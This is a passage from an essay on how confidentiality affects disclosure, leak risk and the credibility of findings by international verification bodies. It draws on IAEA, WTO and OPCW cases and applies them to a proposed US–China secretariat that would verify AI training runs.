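The count of suspected facilities is also hard to interpret. It can fall because a state closed a facility or because the state hid it better. More intelligence sharing could raise the count at first, as the agency learned of sites it had missed.

In *International Trade*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) study secret information that governments submit in trade disputes. Outsiders cannot read it, so they count redactions, since a blacked-out passage shows that somebody submitted something worth hiding. They report that governments provided more sensitive information after the WTO's reforms. The earlier rules could weaken a state's defence. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada had a large amount of information that could have helped to clear it but withheld much of it. Redactions are an imperfect measure, however, because if new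 rules make it easier to black out a passage, redactions will rise even when governments submit the same information as before.

The prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal complained that there would be no indictments without evidence that only governments had. The tribunal then introduced protections such as more closed hearings for witnesses, and the United States shared intelligence that helped to indict Milošević. But he was indicted in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia. The United States had a strong motive to incriminate him by then, and might have shared the intelligence even without the new protections.

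Foreign investment offers a useful test because the arbitration centre weakened confidentiality instead of strengthening it. If confidentiality helps, weakening it should do harm. But leaks and a crisis of legitimacy prompted the change, as Carnegie and Carson's 2018 draft of their theory chapter acknowledges, and those problems could have deterred investors by themselves.

### Did confidentiality cause the cooperation?

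An organisation may adopt confidentiality because its members already want to cooperate more. Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that institutions seldom change without a political shock, and that the end of the Cold War made possible both reform at the IAEA and the war crimes tribunals. The same shock could have produced the results in the table. After 1991, the United States worried less about Russia and more about Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme also gave governments a reason to share more intelligence and the IAEA a reason to accept it.

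The book treats the Cold War as an alternative explanation. As the book's theory predicts, the United States shares intelligence about its rivals far more than about its friends. This pattern is not conclusive, because a government that had simply become more worried about Iran and North Korea would do the same.

Selection is a further problem at the WTO. Cook (2018), who works there, explains in *Confidentiality and Transparency in the WTO's Party-Centric Dispute Settlement System* that the disputing parties strongly influence the procedures in their own case, including extra protection for business secrets. Suppose that 30 of 100 disputes depend on secret business records, and that the parties submit 50 confidential documents in each of those but only 5 in each of the others. If they ask for special protection only in the 30, each protected dispute will have ten times as many confidential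 documents as each unprotected one, even if the protection makes no difference.

Carnegie and Carson reduce this problem by comparing disputes before and after the reforms and separating them by type, but they cannot remove it if the disputes themselves were changing. They identify the subsidy dispute between the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus as the WTO's turning point, and that dispute was bound to involve an unusual amount of secret commercial data.

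The evidence that fear of exposure stops disclosure is stronger than the evidence that confidentiality systems solve the problem. Archives show that in 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised in internal debates that publicity would help other countries prevent and punish the programme, yet the government kept the information to itself. Its motives may have been mixed, since Washington also had reasons to spare Pakistan. The evidence for confidentiality systems comes largely from a few reforms made in turbulent years. It makes it plausible that these systems increase disclosure, but gives a designer little idea of how much extra evidence a given safeguard would bring in. The reviewer in Ethics & International Affairs noticed a related gap, and wanted to know how confidentiality systems differ, what they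 cost and which work best.

### Suppliers choose what to reveal

Even a perfectly secure reporting system holds only the intelligence that states choose to share, and nobody else knows what they have held back. According to Ethics & International Affairs, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and as a result the agency has scrutinized countries such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan.

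Selective confidential reporting can mislead the public even if every finding is true. Suppose that two states each break an agreement four times, and a third state, which is a friend of one and a rival of the other, has evidence of all eight violations. It submits evidence of only three, all by its rival, and the organisation confirms them. The record now shows three violations by the rival and none by the friend, although each committed four.

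Carnegie and Carson suggest that an organisation's reputation can survive this. Outsiders judge how fairly the staff analyse the evidence and can rarely see whether the supply of evidence was balanced. That may be true, but it is not reassuring, since people would then believe in the organisation's legitimacy because they could not see a reason to doubt it.

Selection can also continue at publication. Carnegie and Carson argue in a companion article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that exposing violations can weaken an international rule, partly because everyone learns how often states break it. Governments that enforce the rule and understand this danger therefore publicise only some of the violations they know about.

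One-sided reporting would be less of a problem for an agreement between the United States and China than it is for the IAEA, because each government would have a strong incentive to report the other. Gaps in reporting would more likely involve third countries. If a close American ally hosted an undeclared cluster, Washington might prefer to raise the matter privately rather than report it, and the secretariat would learn of the cluster only if China found and reported it.

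### How the promise breaks

Carnegie and Carson say that the organisations they studied rarely leaked and that people considered their protections broadly reliable. They sensibly point out that small technical bodies develop cultures that reward discretion, and that states usually give their secrets to a short list of staff they have vetted. But some of their evidence comes from interviews with people who work in such organisations. These people have an interest in vouching for the organisations and may never hear of a successful theft.

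The clearest breach occurred during the UN inspections in Iraq. In January 1999, unnamed American officials admitted to the New York Times that American spies had worked under cover in the inspection teams. In March, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military without telling the UN commission in charge. The officials' admission establishes that there was spying, but the details of the equipment rest on the Post's reporting. Later that year, the UN replaced the commission with a body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

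A member state that supplied people, equipment and intelligence used its position to collect more than the inspections needed, without having to steal UN files. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification but warns that it creates risks for the verification organisation as well as for the agency that shares the intelligence. An organisation that refused all such help would be less exposed to misuse by member states but would probably miss more violations.

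Leaks can also come from governments. In 2012, somebody gave the Associated Press a graph that seemed to concern Iranian work on nuclear weapons. The news agency attributed it to officials from a country critical of Iran's programme, so the graph may never have passed through the hands of IAEA staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned at the time that the IAEA had come to depend heavily on information from others and that careless handling would seriously damage its credibility. (Whether such supplied intelligence was true is a separate dispute.)

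In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russians in The Hague with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The equipment was in the boot of a car parked next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Netherlands expelled the men and in October identified them as officers of Russian military intelligence. Russia called their trip routine. The equipment and the car's position make the Dutch account convincing, but the attempt failed, and the case does not show that Russia obtained any inspection data.

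Iran's accusations in 2025 are much less certain. That June, Iranian media published documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel, and claimed they showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Israel killed several nuclear scientists when it attacked Iran the same month. The deaths do not prove a leak, because Israel's own spies had watched the programme for decades and scientists' names also appear in journals. Responding to a related charge that the agency's reports had paved the way for the attack, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that a decision to use force was political and had nothing to do with what the agency reported. A few days before the attack, he had accused Iran of obtaining confidential agency documents.

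Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in early July without proving that anything had leaked. A state acts on its own estimate of the risk, so an allegation that its leaders believe or find useful can end cooperation, just as a real theft can.

### How many people can keep a secret

The more people who can read a file, the more likely it is that one of them will leak it. If n people have access and each has an independent chance q of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

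1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 0.1 per cent, or one leak per thousand people a year. This figure is invented, like those for the firm in the previous section. That firm would join only if the yearly chance of a leak was at most 12.5 per cent.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 133 | 12.46% |
| 134 | 12.55% |
| 200 | 18.1% |

The firm would therefore accept up to 133 people and refuse at 134. These figures are only rough, because nobody knows q. If q were 0.2 per cent, the limit would be 66 people, and if it were 0.05 per cent, it would be 266. The number of people with access still matters a great deal. At the original estimate of q, a secretariat that let 200 people read everything would lose this firm, while one that limited each file to 50 people would keep it even if q were 0.2 per cent.

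The formula assumes that each person's decision to leak is independent, which is a simplification. Colleagues share passwords, managers and grievances, and a government might order all its nationals on the staff to copy the same records. If people tend to leak together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, but when leaks do occur, they are more likely to involve several files at once. An administrator who can open every file is also a bigger risk than an analyst who sees only one.

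Changing n also changes q, because spies who want a file will concentrate on whoever can open it. If cutting the number of readers from 200 to 50 quadrupled the pressure on each remaining reader, and q rose to 0.4 per cent, the yearly chance of a leak would be 18.2 per cent, about what it was before.

Hacking adds a risk that does not depend on n. An intruder who breaks into the server does not care whether 50 people or 200 have permission to read it. If h is the yearly chance of a successful intrusion, and intrusions are independent of leaks by staff, the total risk is

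1 − (1 − h)(1 − q)^n

With h at 5 per cent and q back at 0.1 per cent, 50 readers give a total risk of 9.6 per cent, and the maximum number of readers the firm should accept falls from 133 to 82. With h at 10 per cent, the maximum is 28. Once h passes 12.5 per cent, the firm should stay out even if nobody at the secretariat can read the file. The secretariat can then lower the risk only by improving its computer security or by never holding the data, as in Cankaya's design, where the readable traffic stays at the data centre.

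One official whom Carnegie and Carson interviewed admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson point out that the system was still useful because it kept out almost everyone else. That is a fair answer for a trade body with many members, but a poor one for an agreement between the United States and China, because the government each side most wants to keep out is also among the most capable of breaking in.

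## How much to believe a finding that cannot be checked

Even a secretariat that never leaked would have to persuade people who have not seen its evidence. Suppose it announces that a state has carried out a forbidden training run, and publishes nothing else. How much outsiders should believe the announcement depends on how common violations are, how often the secretariat makes mistakes and how likely it is to be biased. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines these quantities.

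### An accusation without evidence

In a hypothetical example, a state has 1,000 opportunities to break the agreement and does so on 100 of them. An impartial secretariat detects 90 per cent of the violations, so it makes 90 correct accusations. It also wrongly accuses the state in 5 per cent of the 900 innocent cases, which adds 45 false accusations. Someone who is sure that the secretariat is impartial should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a violation from 10 per cent before an accusation to about 67 per cent (90 out of 135) after it.

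In general form, the rule is

P(V | A) = P(A | V)P(V) / [P(A | V)P(V) + P(A | no V)P(no V)]

P(V) is the chance of a violation before anyone hears the accusation, and P(V | A) is the chance afterwards. P(A | V) is the chance that the secretariat accuses a guilty state, and P(A | no V) is the chance that it accuses an innocent one. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of P(A | V) to P(A | no V). An impartial secretariat is 18 times as likely to accuse a guilty state as an innocent one (90% versus 5%), so its accusation is strong evidence of a violation.

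Suppose an outsider thinks the secretariat is as likely to be biased as impartial. In this example, a biased secretariat accuses the state 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the state is guilty. The outsider still expects 90 accusations in the 100 guilty cases, but also expects false accusations in 47.5 per cent of the 900 innocent cases, halfway between the impartial secretariat's 5 per cent and the biased one's 90. That makes about 428 false accusations. Only 90 of the 518 accusations are then correct, so the outsider's belief in the violation should rise from 10 per cent to just 17 per cent.

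Even a small doubt about the secretariat's impartiality should make the accusation much less believable. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the secretariat is impartial should put the probability that the accusation is true at 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for someone who is certain.

An accusation can also damage the credibility of the secretariat that makes it. Across all 1,000 cases, an impartial secretariat would make an accusation 13.5 per cent of the time and a biased one 90 per cent of the time. A doubter who hears an accusation should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the secretariat is impartial from 50 per cent to about 13. This is rational even if the secretariat is impartial and the state is guilty, because the doubter cannot check either.

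This is less of a problem for governments with good intelligence agencies. If satellites and informants had already brought the doubter's estimate of the chance of a violation to 50 per cent, the same accusation would raise it to about 65 per cent. A small state with no such sources would start at 10 per cent and end at 17. When the secretariat keeps its evidence secret, it therefore has the most trouble convincing the governments that rely on it most for information.

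### A second opinion on the same records

Suppose a team of outside analysts, whom the doubter trusts, examines the records and also concludes that the state broke the agreement. The team has the same error rates as an impartial secretariat, and a mistake by the secretariat does not make a mistake by the team more likely. The team will confirm 81 of the 90 correct accusations but only about 21 of the 428 false ones. The doubter's belief that the state broke the agreement should therefore rise to 81 out of 102, or about 79 per cent.

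| Confidence that the secretariat is impartial | Belief after its accusation | Belief after the trusted team agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 43% | 93% |
| 75% | 28% | 87% |
| 50% | 17% | 79% |
| 0% | 10% | 67% |

The independent check helps doubters far more than believers. The doubter, who had lowered their estimate of the chance that the secretariat was impartial to 13 per cent, should also now raise it to about 41 per cent.

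But 79 per cent is effectively an upper limit if both analyses use the same raw data, because their errors will not be independent. A meter that overstates a cluster's activity will mislead both teams, and so will a log that mislabels a permitted job. In the extreme case, every honest mistake comes from the data. The outside team would then always agree with an impartial secretariat, and the doubter's belief would reach only 67 per cent, the same as if the outside team's finding were the only evidence. Someone already certain of the secretariat's impartiality would learn nothing from the second analysis and would stay at 67 per cent instead of rising to 97.

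Re-analysis can therefore settle doubts about the secretariat's staff, but not about the records they received. Suppose that half of the states that cheat hand over forged records that look exactly like innocent ones. The 1,000 cases then include 50 forgers and 900 innocent states, and no analyst can tell them apart from the records alone. However many honest teams clear a state, the chance that it cheated cannot fall below 50 out of 950, or about 5 per cent. Re-analysis also cannot detect cheating that was never recorded.

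In Cankaya's design, the hash would expose an operator who altered the traffic after the tap had copied it, but it would not reveal traffic that never passed through a tap. Detecting such traffic requires evidence the inspected party did not supply, such as satellite images, chip sales records or, in the case of nuclear tests, the readings of independent seismologists.

A promise to publish records can lead people to write less down. Sweden has had far-reaching rules on public access to official documents since the eighteenth century. Because so much of what Swedish officials write will become public, they developed a habit of settling things orally, according to *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010). One critic described the result as "the right to examine empty cabinets". When a commission investigated in 1994 how far the officially neutral country's defence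 authorities had cooperated with NATO, it had to get some of the most important documents from London because the Stockholm archives did not contain them. The access rules may not be the cause, since a neutral country might have kept few records of such dealings anyway. But operators of AI data centres who expected their correspondence with inspectors to be published would have the same reason as Swedish officials to settle things orally.

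### When the secretariat finds nothing

Doubt about the secretariat's impartiality also makes an all-clear less reassuring. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, and an impartial secretariat clears 95 per cent of innocent states and misses 10 per cent of violations. If the outsider trusts the secretariat, an all-clear should lower the estimate to about 1.2 per cent. If the outsider thinks there is an even chance that the secretariat shields the state, and that a shielding secretariat issues an all-clear 95 per cent of the time whatever the truth, the estimate should fall only to 5.8 per cent, about five times as high as with trust.

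The direction of the suspected bias matters as much as its strength.

| The outsider's view of the secretariat | Chance of a violation after an accusation | Chance of a violation after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly impartial | 67% | 1.2% |
| Even chance of bias against the state | 17% | 2.1% |
| Even chance that it shields the state | 51% | 5.8% |

A finding is still convincing when it goes against the secretariat's suspected bias, as when a secretariat suspected of hostility to a state clears it, or one suspected of friendship accuses it. Governments could therefore disagree about a finding from a joint US–China secretariat. Suppose it accused China. A government that saw an even chance that the American staff had biased the secretariat against China would put the probability that the accusation was true at 17 per cent. One that saw an even chance that the Chinese staff were shielding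 China would put it at 51 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly, but neither could show the other the evidence.

Even the remaining 5.8 per cent matters, because a violation could do great harm. In Daley's account, domestic opponents of an agreement use this kind of doubt to demand more access, and a secretariat that can only repeat that it found nothing has little to say in reply.

### Why denial is cheap

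Guilty and innocent states would both deny an accusation, so a denial is almost no evidence about whether the violation happened. It can still weaken belief in the violation by lowering the audience's trust in the secretariat. Suppose the accused state reduces people's confidence in the secretariat's impartiality from 90 to 50 per cent. Their belief in the violation would fall from 43 to 17 per cent. If a trusted outside team had already confirmed the finding, it would fall only from 93 to 79 per cent. States accused by chemical weapons and nuclear inspectors have attacked the inspectors' impartiality in this way.

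Secrecy also makes it safer for an accused state to lie. If the secretariat published the dates and size of the suspicious activity, the state would have to explain them. It might claim that the chips were running a weather model that week, and journalists or rival governments could check that claim against the site's power consumption and the weather service's schedule. If the evidence is sealed, the state can call it a fabrication, and the confidentiality rule prevents the secretariat from replying in detail.

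When the confidentiality rule protects the accused state's own secrets, that state can waive it and ask the secretariat to publish the file. A guilty state would find this harder to do than an innocent one. Refusing would be only mildly suspicious, though, since an honest state may also have valuable secrets in the file.

Openness will not persuade people who reject the source regardless of what it shows. Someone who expects the secretariat to produce equally damning logs whether or not a violation took place should learn nothing from seeing them, and will stay at 10 per cent. If that person thinks the outside analysts are colluding with the secretariat, a second analysis will not help either. De Fine Licht and Naurin add that when the public already dislikes a decision-maker, people tend to read new information as confirming what they thought, and seeing more of the decision-maker does not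 raise its standing.

De Fine Licht and Naurin also note that a rational listener can always dismiss an institution's own account of its reasons, since the institution chooses what to release and has time to make itself look good. Information from a third party is therefore more believable, though less likely to flatter the institution. A secretariat with a credibility problem would gain more from an outside team free to disagree with it than from a longer statement of its own.

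### What an institution owes to outsiders

The dispute about legitimacy is only partly about belief. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when an international institution has a right to be heeded, whatever people think of it. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council.

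On their account, such a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, and it should follow its own procedures and pursue its own goals. No feasible alternative should clearly provide greater benefits. They treat these as strong presumptions, and would make exceptions if the alternatives were bad enough.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution meets the last three conditions, because insiders know much more about how it works. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest checking something easier to observe, which is whether the institution provides the information outsiders would need to judge it. Persistent refusal creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably infer that a car is bad if the seller will not let a competent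 mechanic examine it.

An institution must do more than publish information. People whose interests are not too closely aligned with the institution's must check that the information is reliable and put it in a form the public can use. Outsiders must also be able to contest the terms of the institution's accountability, including whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An AI secretariat could likewise fully satisfy Washington and Beijing and still owe an explanation to every other country that a missed violation would endanger.

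How much this argument requires an inspectorate to disclose is debatable. The argument mostly concerns information about how an institution works, so the secretariat might meet much of it by publishing its methods, error rates and reasons while keeping the raw data secret. But it is hard to judge whether the secretariat followed its own procedures in a disputed case without knowing something about that case.

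The comparison with the used car is also imperfect, because an honest seller has little reason to turn the mechanic away, whereas an honest secretariat has promised firms and governments that it will protect their data. Its refusal, like a state's refusal of an inspection, is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. But the buyer only needs a mechanic they trust to inspect the car, which suggests that a cleared team of outside analysts could answer much of the objection, provided that the secretariat did not choose the team.

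Buchanan and Keohane concede that openness can do harm. For example, negotiators who know the public is watching may posture, which makes a breakdown more likely. They still want a very strong presumption of openness, which an institution could rebut with good reasons. They argue that further public discussion can correct the ills of too much transparency, whereas "there can be no democratic response to secret action" by unaccountable bureaucracies. This argument is weaker for verification data than for trade policy, because public discussion cannot undo the harm once a rival has learned a training method.

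They also expect officials to behave better when many outside groups hold scattered pieces of information, because the officials cannot predict when someone will put the pieces together. But firms and armed forces fear that a rival will do the same by combining chip records with satellite images and power data. A regime that published enough detail to make the secretariat behave better might also reveal what it had promised to protect.

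### Experiments on open and closed decisions

Buchanan and Keohane expect outsiders to discount what they cannot check. A group of political scientists at the University of Gothenburg has tested a version of this prediction in experiments. Participants read about a decision and then judged the process, the decision or the institution. The researchers randomly varied how open the process was.

In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) asked upper secondary students about a school conference at which student and teacher representatives and the principal set rules on mobile phones in class and on complaints against teachers. The experiment had five versions. In two, the representatives met behind closed doors, and in one of those they explained their reasons afterwards. In the other three, students could watch the meeting through a web camera. One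 of these versions included no extract from the meeting, one included an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and changed their minds, and one included an extract in which they bargained and made threats.

The students found the closed meeting without reasons less fair than every other version. They found a closed meeting followed by reasons about as fair as the version with a camera, where they knew they could watch but saw nothing, and the version that showed them the bargaining. They found only the respectful debate fairer than the closed meeting with reasons.

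A second experiment had nearly the opposite result. Ordinary citizens read newspaper articles about a decision to end public funding for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. The articles varied who had made the decision, whether a citizens' panel had advised them and whether the article put the decision in a good or bad light. De Fine Licht and Naurin report that trust in health-care institutions was highest in the control group, which learned what the decision was but not who had made it or how. Even people who read a favourable account of the citizens' panel had less trust. The researchers think this is because people dislike being reminded that somebody has to weigh health against money.

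A later study, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht 2014), supports the idea that the subject matters. It argues that transparency is less effective where decisions involve trade-offs over human life or well-being. The experiment had more than 1,000 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). AI verification also concerns danger to human life, but a finding that a state broke a rule is not such a trade-off, so the result may not apply.

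The most awkward result for advocates of openness comes from an experiment with 1,099 participants that de Fine Licht published the same year in *Transparency actually*. People who perceived a decision as transparent considered the process fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. But their perceptions depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, rather than on actual transparency, which had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision. If the same holds for a secretariat, an accused state that keeps calling it secretive could do as much harm as real secrecy. The secretariat could also win trust by merely appearing open, which would improve its sociological legitimacy but not its normative legitimacy.

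Drawing on five experiments, de Fine Licht concludes in her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, that justifying a decision can do as much for legitimacy as more demanding kinds of transparency, and sometimes more. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer reviewed early work by several researchers and found that transparency seemed to have hardly any effect on trust in government, but they warned that such general results could hide real differences between settings.

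Evidence about international organisations is thinner. In the 1990s, after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the European Union opened up its lawmaking by giving the public more access to documents and publishing ministers' votes, partly in the hope of regaining public support. De Fine Licht and Naurin think the effect on public opinion is impossible to isolate because so much else was changing, though later failed ratifications and poor poll results suggest that the public did not become as acquiescent as before. Ministers also adapted by holding long private lunches before the televised meetings, according to a former European commissioner.

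Openness without influence may cause resentment. In some of the research that De Fine Licht and Naurin reviewed, people reacted worse to having a say with little influence than to having no say at all. A country that hosts AI chips but has no seat on the secretariat's governing body might react the same way if it received evidence of a violation and could do nothing about it.

None of these experiments tested a finding like the secretariat's. Their participants judged what a school or health service should do, whereas an AI finding is a claim about what a state has done, and it may be false. No accused party called the evidence a forgery, and no outside team re-examined it. The participants were students and members of the public, while the first audience for an AI finding would be governments with their own intelligence agencies and interests. Published reasons succeeded in the school experiment,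 which is encouraging for a body that must keep secrets, but the students had no particular cause to suspect that their representatives had made the reasons up.

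## Disputed findings at the chemical weapons and nuclear inspectorates

Nobody in the Gothenburg experiments was accused of anything, so the best record of how accused governments respond to findings they cannot fully check comes from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both have published findings while withholding part of the evidence. More of that evidence usually came out later, through release or leaks, but it rarely changed a government's position.

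### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British experts identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain also asked the OPCW to check the experts' identification of the poison.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) reports that inspectors took blood from the Skripals and a third victim, Nicholas Bailey, collected samples around the city, and obtained portions of samples that British authorities had already gathered. Outside laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it very pure. The public summary does not name the chemical or address who made it.

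| Information | Public | Member states | OPCW secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of Britain's identification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name and structure of the chemical | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratories' full reports | No | No | Yes |

The United Kingdom told the OPCW's Executive Council that member states could read the organisation's full report because Britain had asked for all of them to receive it. But Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü explained in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the secretariat withholds the laboratories' own reports from states to protect the laboratories' identity.

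In a speech attached to his *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (2018), Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, objected to the omission of the chemical's name and complained that saying it in an open Security Council meeting would break the OPCW's confidentiality rules. Secrecy about a nerve agent's structure may stop others from copying it, but Nebenzia said the formula had been in an American database since 1998. He had already mentioned a Novichok called A-234 in the Council two weeks earlier.

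He also asked how intact nerve agent could still be in one victim's blood after 18 days, and suggested that somebody had injected it shortly before the inspectors took the sample. Readers of only the public summary could not judge whether this was a serious chemical puzzle or an attempt to confuse people.

The dispute then turned to a laboratory report that very few people could read. On 14 April, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia had received confidential information from the laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* (2018), he claimed the samples contained BZ, an agent once in NATO arsenals, and a chemical used to make it.

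Üzümcü said four days later that the OPCW's laboratory had put the BZ precursor in a control sample, which it sends out with the real samples to test the laboratories. If a laboratory misses a chemical that the OPCW planted, or finds one in a clean sample, its other results are suspect. The two laboratories that received the precursor had reported it, as they should have. Lavrov's source had therefore probably seen a genuine result and either misunderstood it or left out the context.

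The Spiez laboratory could not correct him or defend its work, even after Russia revealed its identity, which had been confidential. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), a commentary by a specialist on chemical weapons, quotes a spokesman as saying that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything.

Russia's position did not change when the OPCW explained the control sample and the head of its laboratory briefed the Council. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2018), Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, demanded access to the victims, the OPCW's analysis and all of Britain's information on the case. After the meeting he added that Russian experts had to take part in the whole investigation, according to Interfax's *Russia insists on access to Skripals, Russian investigators' participation* (2018). The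 OPCW could have released its laboratory data, but it could not have met the other demands, and the last would also have given the main suspect a role in investigating itself.

Shulgin was right that the OPCW had not traced the chemical to Russia. The OPCW's public summary supports him on this, and Britain needed other evidence for its case against Russia. He also claimed that the OPCW had given the detailed chemical analysis only to London, which appears to conflict with Üzümcü's statement that no state receives the laboratories' full reports. The two men may have meant different documents, but outsiders cannot check.

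### The first Douma finding

The second case began on 7 April 2018, when the forces of Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, were attacking Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Dozens of people died in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Another cylinder turned up on a bed in a nearby building. Assad's opponents accused his air force of dropping chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the scene.

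Russia committed itself to an explanation before the OPCW had published any findings. On 26 April, in his *Closing Remarks by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (2018), Shulgin told other states that they had just seen convincing proof of a "blatant provocation" by the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The OPCW's interim report came in July, when laboratories had tested only 29 of 129 samples. The tests pointed to possible chlorine use but found no nerve agent, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018).

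The OPCW's 106-page *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) followed on 1 March. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and suggested that the cylinders had fallen from the air. It did not name a culprit, but only the government's side had aircraft over Douma, so the finding clearly implicated that side.

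Syria sent critical comments within ten days, and Russia did so in April. The OPCW then published written answers to both, which al-bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019) describes as unusual. Russia's objections at this stage were partly technical. In a May aide-memoire, the Russian Federation (2019) called the conclusions of the OPCW's experts "probabilistic" but did not question their competence.

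### Dissent inside the OPCW

That May, a website critical of the official account of the war published an engineering assessment of the two cylinders by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson disagreed with the mission about how the cylinders had reached the buildings. The mission had not mentioned his assessment in its final report.

Director-General Fernando Arias, who succeeded Üzümcü, discussed the document privately with member states on 28 May. The OPCW later published his statement online, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019). Arias said the secretariat encouraged internal debate and staff had considered a range of views. He was describing how the mission reached its decision, whereas the public dispute was about why it had rejected Henderson's engineering analysis.

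WikiLeaks then published a leaked internal email in November and five more documents in December. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* notes that four of the six concerned the drafting of the interim report, which the mission had replaced months earlier, and that supporters of a critic known as "Alex" had by then spent weeks spreading his claims as established fact. Anyone who wanted to check those claims had to wait until the leakers chose to publish.

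In January 2020, Russia called a special meeting at the United Nations to challenge the finding (Masterson, 2020, *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*). Henderson sent a statement. According to a Russian summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said that he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

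By then the OPCW was already investigating how the assessment had leaked. Arias had opened an inquiry in July 2019, and it finished in February 2020. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to two former inspectors as A and B and gives reasons to discount their dissent:

- Inspector A, the author of the assessment, had a minor supporting role and did not see the later witness interviews, laboratory results or expert studies.
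- Inspector B never left the command post in Damascus, agreed in writing to the interim report, and left the OPCW six months before the final one.
- The mission did most of its analysis after both men had stopped working on it, and consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

The investigators interviewed 29 people, but neither dissenter cooperated, so the account is missing their side. They found that both men had broken confidentiality rules but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. They did not investigate whether Henderson's engineering was right, and the confidentiality breaches are not evidence that it was wrong.

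In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW asked for the three experts' reports, with names and addresses removed, so that states could compare them with Henderson's assessment. In its reply, the OPCW explained how it had authorised and protected the experts' work but did not address the request for their reports. It also confirmed that the inquiry had not been intended to assess the content of the leaked information.

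Syria also asked about Henderson's role, saying that an official OPCW notification in April 2018 had listed him as a member of the team visiting Douma. The OPCW repeated that only Inspector B had belonged to the fact-finding mission and did not explain the notification. Perhaps the list included support staff, which would make both accounts true. Russia wanted the dissenting experts to answer questions from member states but said the OPCW had refused every such request, according to Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry hopes to get answers from OPCW experts* (2019).

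These requests were reasonable, whatever the motives behind them. The experts' reports might have contained protected data or revealed who wrote them, but the OPCW gave neither reason in its reply, which needlessly left Syria with a good argument.

No team independent of both the secretariat and the accused government examined the whole file and published its conclusions. The secretariat chose the three experts itself. Inspector A, against instructions, recruited university professors to help him. He falsely told them that the OPCW had engaged them and gave them only part of the evidence.

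### The 2023 attribution

In June 2018, OPCW member states created a separate team to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In its report on Douma, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people (OPCW, 2023).

The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also commissioned computer models and test drops of similar cylinders. Its published explanation is much more detailed than the page and a half on Salisbury, and readers can follow how the team answered particular objections.

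One objection, raised by Russia, was that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, to avoid being shot down. The team's modelling suggested that a cylinder had fallen from less than 1,000 metres. Military analysts and helicopter pilots told the team that a drop from that height was technically possible, and the attack happened after sunset, when a helicopter is harder to see. The team asked Syria and Russia for flight data that could have settled the question, but neither provided any.

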